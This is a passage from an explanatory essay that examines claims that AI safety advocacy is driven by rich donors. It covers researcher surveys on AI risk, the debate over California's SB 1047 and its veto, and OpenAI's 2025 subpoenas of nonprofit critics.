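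Alexander's second argument is that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long written debate on the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body. Amodei's recent calls for companies to coordinate a slowdown are recognisably the same idea.

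This is strong evidence against a corporate plot, but weaker evidence against the theory that donors are behind the worry, which Alexander was not trying to refute. Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, another of Alexander's examples, both left OpenAI to start nonprofits of the kind the donors support. Amodei's debate in 2013 was about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was funded by donations. Alexander also states that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had only just left one. When he mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, he makes the kind of argument from money that he objects to in the rest of the essay.

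Hinton and Bengio are harder to explain with the donor theory. Both were famous and well employed before they warned about extinction, and neither needed a grant from Moskovitz.

Sacks also claimed that the money turned the American public against AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that preoccupy the billionaires. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, one would expect the public to share their fears. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the donors mainly targeted elite institutions over the past decade, and paying online creators to reach a mass audience was a change of strategy. The founder of ControlAI, one of the groups paying creators, was still complaining in April 2026 of a "massive awareness gap with the public". The Chinese poll doesn't show that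 philanthropy caused the American public's attitudes, because China and the United States differ in too many other ways.

### The survey of 1,580 researchers

Alexander's main evidence about unaffiliated experts is a 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the latest in a series that began in 2016, covering people who have published at the leading AI conferences and journals. Alexander says most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

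The organisers explain their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mainly with figures from the 2023 edition, which they say was very similar. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could reach who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part so that the sample would not consist only of enthusiasts, and it randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of the same question. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

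Researchers who already feared AI may have been more likely to reply, but they alone can't have produced the result. AI Impacts checked for this bias by looking only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023 their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something like it was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only about a tenth of all respondents said the topic was a particular interest. Some bias remains possible, since 85% of the people invited never answered.

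The forecasts deserve less trust than the sampling. In 2023 the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. People who quote the extinction figure tend to leave out that 68% of respondents that year thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts itself says the forecasts are probably not very reliable. It thinks their value is in refuting the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, which even rough guesses can do.

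AI Impacts also acknowledges ties to the AI safety community. In its *FAQ*, it responds to the suspicion that it shapes results to please its funders. It says money for such work has been easy to find, so there was little need to please anyone. That isn't very reassuring, since funders might be generous because they like the results. The better answer is that outsiders can check the work, because AI Impacts has published the questions, the response rates and, for 2023, open-source code for reanalysing the data.

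A second large survey appears to contradict the first. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Another 4% mentioned keeping AI under human control. AI Impacts, which has an interest in defending its own survey, puts the response rate of what appears to be the same study at 4%.

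The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the long run and still worry most about fraud and propaganda this year. But anyone who cites the first survey to suggest that AI researchers worry a lot about extinction has to explain the second. Karanam also found that the 3% figure was the same in universities and in industry, which fits Alexander's claim that company staff are no more alarmed than anyone else.

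In more recent surveys, experts lean towards concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things continued as they were. A loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, a threshold far below extinction. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

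Most likely, the donors came across a worry that some researchers already had, and paid others to study it, organise around it and raise it in Washington. Without the donors the movement would surely be smaller and poorer, though no one knows how much smaller. Matheny's remark about RAND suggests that it would also have had less influence on the Biden administration.

### Who would gain from the rules?

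Regulatory capture does happen, and Sacks had a familiar mechanism in mind. Audits, lawyers and reports cost about the same whether a company has fifty customers or fifty million, so a rule that applies to every company is a heavier burden on small ones.

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Lehane's proposal would also spare start-ups. It is hard to see how a rule could destroy small companies that it doesn't cover. Sacks was complaining about both the number and the content of state bills. Other bills may set a lower revenue threshold, but that would be a reason to criticise those bills specifically.

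The large companies' behaviour doesn't fit the charge well either. If these rules clearly enriched the leading labs, OpenAI's president would have had little reason to help fund a network that opposes the rules.

A more plausible version of the charge is that Anthropic could gain from rules it sincerely believes in. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results loses little when the law requires it, while a rival that doesn't has to catch up. Amodei's remarks from 2017 are good evidence that the belief is sincere, but they don't show who would profit. A slowdown agreed between the leading companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both floated in 2026, deserves more suspicion than a reporting law because it could keep the current leaders ahead.

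Two of the biggest donors to AI safety groups, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic, the company that Sacks accuses of profiting from the groups' work. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. Replies to Sacks tend to omit this link, which makes it fair to ask about the donors' motives. Nobody has published a document or an admission showing that either man funded advocacy to raise the value of his shares, so the claim of a deliberate scheme remains an allegation.

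Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarised Sacks's claim as saying that safety talk is "a mere commercial tactic", and called it a convenient line for accelerationists, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Hoffman's firm owns part of Anthropic. If a financial stake disqualified a speaker, both Sacks's attack and Hoffman's defence would have to be dismissed.

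### When does it matter who pays?

Who funds a speaker matters when a legislator has only the speaker's word to go on. It also matters when someone counts how many organisations share a view. If one foundation supports twenty organisations that warn of the same danger, and chose them because they shared its view, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of twenty independent groups. Weiss-Blatt's maps are useful for spotting this kind of overlap, although sharing a funder and a vocabulary does not show that the groups take orders.

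Funding stops mattering once the audience can check the claim. Researchers can test whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen, and the result is the same whoever paid for the test. Rejecting the result because of who paid is a form of ad hominem argument, often called the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin when better evidence is available.

Sacks makes a second mistake by treating a discredited warning as reassurance. A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. If a paid advocate would give the same warning in either case, it should leave a listener's estimate of the danger unchanged. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance of catastrophe before hearing the advocate should still think so after learning about the grant.

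Funding helps explain the Center for AI Safety's best-known work, but less than critics suppose. The *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war, with a list of expert signatories. Coefficient Giving's grants help explain how the Center could afford to collect the signatures, but not why a professor with a secure salary would sign.

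Criticism of advocates' credentials is much like criticism of their funding. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected that a documentary set the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. The objection is reasonable to raise, because a film that asks viewers to trust its experts should choose them with care. But her description omits that Yudkowsky has also been writing about AI risk for more than twenty years.

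Funding also determines which worries get an office and a staff, and pointing out the fallacy does not answer this objection. Several critics with no evident stake in AI companies raise it, and it is a better complaint than Sacks's. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written about the 2023 edition of the AI Impacts survey, reports the view that a preoccupation with speculative disasters draws attention and research away from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, criticises executives more than advocates. She argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption lets everyone ignore data centres and military AI while the executives get rich.

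Both arguments can hold even if everyone is honest and the catastrophe forecasts turn out to be reasonable. A foundation that places AI fellows in Congress helps determine which dangers Congress hears about. In the London survey that Karanam reported, no single worry dominated, but about three times as many researchers named misuse as existential risk.

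## What was said about the backers of California's SB 1047?

Opponents of AI regulation first used the argument about rich donors against a major bill in 2024. In February of that year, Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, which aimed to stop the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped write and promote it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

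### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that this was about ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The bill also covered models made by heavily fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on new data.

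Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

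The legislature amended the bill repeatedly, so a claim about it could be true one month and false another. The table compares the text the committee proposed on 18 June with the final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Provision | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance", which did not mean certainty | "Reasonable care" |
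| Yearly statement of compliance | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no perjury clause |
| Ability to shut down | Covered models, and derivatives that the developer controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at any price | Same threshold, but only above $10 million |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 |

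### Jail, open models and start-ups

Two investment firms led the public campaign against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote an open letter that more than 140 companies signed.

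The Y Combinator letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Perjury requires a knowing lie, so a wrong prediction about a model does not qualify. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) agreed and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges.

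Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered that company officers would have had to swear to matters of judgement, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause. An officer who left out a remote disaster might fear prosecution, so lawyers would advise listing every imaginable risk, and the state would learn little from the certificates. That is a sensible objection to the perjury clause, which the legislature later removed. But it doesn't make Y Combinator's sentence true, because an honest failure to foresee misuse was never a crime under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's milder claim, that the bill created criminal liability "in some cases", was accurate for the companies the bill covered.

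The claim about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, is harder to judge. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI", Fortune (2024) reported. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, blamed the shutdown requirement, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener had already responded to similar claims by saying that the June amendments made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

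SB 1047's June text left some doubt about whether developers had to be able to shut down models outside their control. It limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out. Wiener read the duty as covering only models a developer controlled, which was the more natural reading because the text counted unmodified copies as derivatives. Brookings still considered it ambiguous whether Li had misrepresented the bill. The August amendments applied the limit to covered models too.

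Even so, SB 1047 would have made it riskier to release the largest models openly. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that other people's versions of a model did not cause a catastrophe, and Brookings notes that users could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that it was careless to release a dangerous model whose safeguards were so easy to remove. It was therefore fair to say that the bill made these models harder to release, but not that it banned them.

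Opponents also said that the bill would burden small companies. This complaint was stronger in spring, because the definition that the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined had no $100 million floor and included some models on grounds other than computing power. Wiener added the floor to protect start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI start-ups, including some it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train models. Some start-ups could have crossed the line, but the floor applied to spending on computing for one model, not to money raised.

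The firm's other arguments about start-ups were worse. It wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", but the bill defined developers as only those who did the initial training or whose fine-tuning exceeded a computing threshold. The firm also counted at least three existing models as above the fine-tuning threshold, but they had used that much computing in their entire training. None was a fine-tuned version of a covered model, because no covered model existed yet. The firm was right that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and the legislature added one of $10 million.

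Critics also claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech rightly called such proof "virtually impossible", but when they wrote, the bill already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

Wiener's letter contained an error too. He told the firms that the state attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to Brookings, the bill at that point still let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic later asked for that power to be removed, and the August amendments largely removed it, which made the final bill considerably weaker.

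### Objections that deserved an answer

Some critics understood the bill and still disliked it. Brookings treats the dispute over whether to regulate AI models or only their uses as a real philosophical difference. Respected researchers took both sides. The Markup (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and Li opposed it. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* includes a statement from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of Fast.AI, that the bill risked hindering California's leadership, which is a forecast that could be honest even if wrong.

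The California Chamber of Commerce correctly identified a flaw in an early version of the bill. That version exempted developers who could show that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but they had to show this before training the model, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly committee accepted the point and removed the exemption. This made the bill stricter in one respect, since every developer of a covered model now had to assess its risks.

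The committee also had doubts about fine-tuning, which was behind much of the open-source worry. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it using nearly a third of the computing power set as the main threshold. In its analysis, the committee compared GPT-4's training data, which was 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) according to leaked specifications, with the roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning that could begin to change a model's behaviour, according to OpenAI's guidance. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. It kept the threshold but let a new state body revise it from 2027.

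Open-source developers also won a change to the bill. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an amendment in early June that addressed their concern about shutdown, before the changes of late June and August. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, registered as a supporter on condition of further amendments. In an open letter that May, Wiener (2024) himself distinguished "thoughtful, good faith concerns" from inaccurate and inflammatory posts.

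Disinterested critics were not always more accurate than interested ones. A business lobby identified the impossible exemption, while researchers at Caltech misdescribed the standard of proof. Supporters of the bill complained that Li had founded a company backed by a16z, and that neither Fortune, which published her article, nor the members of Congress who cited it had mentioned this. Both should have disclosed the connection, but anyone could check Li's claim against the bill.

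### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most serious personal charge concerned Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. Within days of the company's public launch on 16 July 2024, the technology news site Pirate Wires (2024) argued that he could profit from a market the bill would create.

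Hendrycks replied that the required audits would check whether a company had done what it said it had done, as an accounting firm does, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that such an auditor would still need test results, and that developers might buy Gray Swan's tools to produce them. It also noted that the company's website called Hendrycks a co-founder and "Chief Strategy Advisor", while his reply called him only an adviser.

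On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company took no position on SB 1047 and said that it would never be a compliance auditor. Its statement did not give the size of the stake. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, corrected its initial report that Hendrycks gave up $20 million. Hendrycks says he turned down $20 million of shares in Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Gray Swan stake was worth far less. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he was already advising xAI for $1 a year when he also became an adviser to the data company Scale AI in November 2024, for $12 a year, and that he held no equity in either role.

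It was fair to raise Hendrycks's conflict of interest. He had testified for the bill on 2 July, two weeks before his company was announced, and legislators who relied on his advice had good reason to want to know about his stake in it. The stake and its disposal are documented.

The further suggestion that Hendrycks shaped the bill to make money is only alleged, and the bill's history counts against part of it. The version that reached the Assembly committee had an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The committee made outside audits mandatory, and Pirate Wires offered no evidence that Hendrycks had asked for this. The bill already required safety testing, so this history doesn't rebut the argument about Gray Swan's testing tools. But the bill applied to only a handful of companies, and nine days after the launch Hendrycks had agreed to give up any share of the profits.

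Pirate Wires also wrote that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, then the Fund's senior policy counsel, said the Fund gave technical advice and Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Both descriptions fit a sponsored bill, and neither implies anything improper, since trade associations also help write bills.

### Was it an effective altruist bill?

Other attacks targeted the whole movement. Pirate Wires described the Center for AI Safety as "closely associated with Effective Altruism", and the newsletter From the New World wrote that the bill "serves only AI Doom's billionaire donors".

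This is partly true. The Center had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and its lobbying arm helped to draft the bill. Many of the roughly forty supporters that the Assembly committee listed in June were AI safety research groups, student safety societies and small AI firms, so a legislator who judged the breadth of support by the length of the list would have overestimated it.

The bill also had backers outside effective altruism. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that wanted AI's benefits shared widely, and Astral Codex Ten credits it with the idea for CalCompute. The June list of supporters also included the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined later. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom the blog quotes, complained that many of the actors neither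 knew nor cared much about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. If he is right, their support was shallow, but it still did not come from effective altruism.

The charge of regulatory capture was also weak, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill and Anthropic moved towards support only after winning changes. OpenAI later demanded documents about SB 1047 from some of its nonprofit critics.

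The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Plural Policy (2024). A small movement can draft and lobby for a bill but cannot win those majorities by itself.

### Why did Newsom veto it?

Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill might hold back useful innovation. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) also highlighted his concern about which models the bill covered.

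Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not show that the misstatements worked. He did not base the veto on claims about jail or a ban on open models. He objected that the bill left out small models, which was nearly the opposite of a16z and Y Combinator's claim that it would cover too many companies. He did share their worry about innovation, but so did many people who had described the bill correctly.

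Newsom may have had reasons for vetoing SB 1047 beyond those he stated. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, suggests that he listened to donors. The investor Ron Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This evidence is circumstantial, and even if Conway did change Newsom's mind, he may have done so as an old ally, without any help from the public campaign.

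Influence is easier to trace before the bill reached Newsom, when a series of citations made one contested reading of the shutdown requirement look like a view shared by several authorities. Members of Congress cited Li's article about the requirement in a letter against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited both Li and the letter. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter opposing the bill.

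The misstatements may also have changed the text of the bill. According to Brookings, the false claim about certainty probably helped to remove the "reasonable assurance" standard, and Wiener's side made other concessions to calm opposition based partly on misconceptions. It is hard to say how much the misstatements mattered, because the same amendments also addressed reasonable objections. For example, "reasonable care", which replaced "reasonable assurance", would have been easier for courts to apply because it has centuries of case law behind it.

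The stock market's reaction to the veto was a rough test of the claim that SB 1047 would devastate the industry. Astral Codex Ten notes that prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before, so the veto should have lifted AI shares if investors expected serious damage. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. The test could easily miss harm to small private companies. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the next year.

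## Why did OpenAI subpoena its nonprofit critics?

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, to which none of the nonprofits was a party. The company said it wanted to find out whether Musk or another competitor was paying its critics, while several of the critics said it was trying to scare them off. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published what two of the subpoenas demanded.

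### Musk's suit and the search for hidden backers

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million during its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He first sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped the case the day before a hearing in June, and filed a broader suit in federal court two months later. He argued, among other things, that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

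OpenAI was considering a restructuring at the time. The nonprofit that controlled it would continue to exist, but would exchange its economic interest in the business for shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. Musk was one of many opponents. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reported that more than 30 former employees had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* also mentions a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups.

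In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days. OpenAI countersued in April, calling the offer a "sham bid" and the latest phase of a campaign of harassment (OpenAI, 2025). It listed public attacks, a demand for corporate records and lawsuits it called meritless as earlier phases, but it did not list payments to nonprofits.

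OpenAI had some reason to look for hidden partners. It said that several investors behind the bid remained unidentified. Musk also disclosed that he had talked to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing it, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta took part, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025). OpenAI had subpoenaed Meta in June, and Quartz reports that OpenAI relied on a court order of 9 July treating evidence about the bid as relevant. That explains why Zuckerberg's name appears in the later subpoenas. But the talks between Musk and Zuckerberg are hardly evidence that either of them was paying a consumer group.

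OpenAI's suspicion of nonprofits predated the subpoenas. In February 2025 the new Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity sponsored AB 501, a California bill whose first version could have halted the company's restructuring. (The bill's author rewrote it the next month.) OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary then wrote to the Coalition, noting that its positions echoed Musk's and asking who funded it. The Coalition replied through Politico that Musk was not a funder, and it named two of its funders: the Harvard law professor Larry Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024.

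It was fair for OpenAI to ask who funded the Coalition, which was so new that it had not yet filed any tax documents showing its income. But the resemblance between the Coalition's arguments and Musk's was weak evidence that he funded it, because anyone who thought OpenAI was betraying a charity would have said much the same things.

### The seven recipients

Verge reporter Hayden Field identified seven nonprofits that had disclosed receiving subpoenas. The table draws mainly on Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) and Belanger's *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* (2025).

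| Nonprofit | What it had done | Reported connection to Musk or his suit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Criticised the restructuring; worked on SB 53 | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments |
| The Midas Project | Co-published The OpenAI Files, a critical report; organised an open letter | None |
| San Francisco Foundation | Led a petition to California's attorney general | None; had told OpenAI so months earlier |
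| Ekō | Campaigns against large companies as a consumer watchdog | Had campaigned against Musk |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on extreme risks from AI | Named beside Musk in OpenAI's demands |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Drew demands about two California bills | None |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Sponsored AB 501 | Similar arguments; denies taking his money |

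Encode had the clearest connection to the case because it had filed an amicus brief, a document in which an outsider gives a court its view of a dispute. Kwon said it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and that this raised "legitimate questions". A court can reasonably want to know who is behind such a brief. But Encode gave an ordinary reason for filing it. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that OpenAI had promised to serve the public as a nonprofit and should keep that promise.

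The Future of Life Institute also had ties to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. These ties make OpenAI's suspicion easier to understand, but a ten-year-old gift does not show that he was paying for criticism of the company in 2025.

Ekō was an unlikely group for Musk to fund. Earlier that year it had put up a billboard in Times Square showing a grinning Musk in a crown, as part of a campaign to get him fired from his government job. According to Belanger, Ekō had also told OpenAI before the subpoena arrived that more than 70% of its money came from small online donations. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, had also criticized Musk, saying he ran xAI so badly that he made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

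Kwon described the Midas Project as one of several groups, "some of them suddenly newly formed", that joined in after Musk sued. Johnston countered in October 2025 that the group was 19 months old. It was therefore founded within weeks of Musk's first suit, so Kwon's chronology was about right, but many organisations concerned about AI were founded in those years.

### What did OpenAI ask for?

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode and Calvin each received a subpoena in early August. Kwon posted the list of demands in October to show that they were really about Musk. *OpenAI #15*, Zvi Mowshowitz's hostile commentary on the affair, transcribes all nine demands. The table paraphrases them and adds what OpenAI could have learned about Musk from each.

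| No. | What OpenAI wanted from Encode | What it could show about Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk or his associates played in founding Encode | Backing, directly |
| 2 | Documents on coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in work concerning OpenAI or the suit | Coordination, mixed with ordinary contact between two safety groups |
| 3 | Messages exchanged with the same people and groups about OpenAI or the suit | The same |
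| 4 | Documents on any gift, loan or investment from Musk, direct or indirect | Funding, directly |
| 5 | Documents sufficient to show every funder, with amounts and dates | Funding, along with every unrelated donor |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | Little, except by chance |
| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any coordination with Musk | Little outside the part about Musk |
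| 8 | Documents on any part Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI | Coordination on the letter |
| 9 | Documents on Musk's bid or any other bid for OpenAI | A role in the bid |

The first, fourth and eighth demands fit OpenAI's explanation well. Even Mowshowitz, who calls the affair "paranoid lawfare", did not fault the company for the fourth. Calvin said that if OpenAI had asked Encode only about its funders and its contacts with Musk, one could perhaps argue that the company was acting in good faith.

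There is also a decent defence of the fifth demand. A donor can give through an intermediary, so a charity may not know where its money came from. Encode could truthfully answer "none" to the fourth demand even if it had received Musk's money. With a full list of donors, OpenAI could have looked for intermediaries itself. The demand was also worded more narrowly than the others, since "documents sufficient to show" means that a list would do. But OpenAI could have asked only about large gifts made after Musk first sued, which would have covered most of what it said it feared without exposing small donors.

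The sixth and seventh demands are much harder to defend. Kwon wrote that groups without relevant information "can simply respond that way". An organisation with no money from Musk can answer the fourth demand in a line, but Encode could not answer the seventh that way, because it had spent months working on SB 53 and had many documents about the bill, nearly all of which would have been irrelevant to Musk.

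Kwon answered that the word "all" is standard in subpoenas because lawyers start with broad requests and then negotiate. He complained that critics had focused on one word and ignored the hundreds of others that showed what OpenAI wanted. Lawyers do work that way, but the seventh demand is broad because of how the sentence is structured, not because of the word "all". It asks for everything about the bill and then lists coordination with Musk as one thing included in that request. If OpenAI had wanted only the material on coordination, it could have deleted the first half of the sentence. Jeremy Howard, who had opposed SB 1047 and was no ally of the safety groups, read the published text and told Kwon that it did not support his account.

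Calvin's description of the subpoena was also a little stronger than its text. He said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. None of the nine demands mentions legislators or students, but the sixth and seventh would have covered those messages, so his reading was fair.

### The other subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August, a man knocked at Johnston's door in Oklahoma with legal papers while Johnston was away in California. Johnston later received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the Midas Project. Kwon also published the demands made of Johnston and pointed out that they did not mention SB 53. The demands included all of the group's funding sources and all documents on OpenAI's governance or on potential investment in the company.

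A request for documents about OpenAI's governance would turn up very little at most organisations, but it covered much of the Midas Project's work. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former employees. The open letter had more than 10,000 signatories, and the group held some of their private details. Johnston said that complying would, in effect, have meant handing over a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

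Johnston also pointed out that anyone could have looked up the group's tax form, which showed that it took in less than $75,000 the previous year. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he told Field. The form makes it rather implausible that the group was a well-funded front, though it does not rule out a small gift or one made after the year it covers.

OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for everything it had on AB 501 and SB 1047. The AB 501 demand made some sense, because the bill could have blocked the restructuring that Musk was suing to block. If he had secretly arranged the bill, it would have belonged in OpenAI's account of his campaign. SB 1047 had nothing to do with the restructuring, and Governor Newsom had vetoed it months before Musk's bid. Musk did support SB 1047, but OpenAI didn't need a subpoena to learn that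 because he had done so publicly.

O'Leary gave a broader reason for the subpoenas. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes her as wanting "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", including whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors. This is a legitimate question for public debate, and safety groups ask the same about Leading the Future. But a general interest in transparency does not justify a subpoena, which has to help decide a lawsuit.

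### What the law allows

Before an American trial, each side can demand evidence from the other and from outsiders, a process called discovery. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer in the case can subpoena outsiders without first getting a judge's approval.

The demands still have limits. The order in *Agrawal v. Musk*, another federal case against Musk, sets out the usual test. The information must be relevant to a party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, which depends partly on whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. Rule 45 also requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense on the recipient, and courts can penalise those who don't.

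A recipient who thinks a subpoena goes too far can send written objections, normally within 14 days. Once it objects, it doesn't have to hand over the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order. The recipient can also file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The judge must do so if the subpoena demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden. Encode sent objections, which is cheaper than filing a motion, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied.

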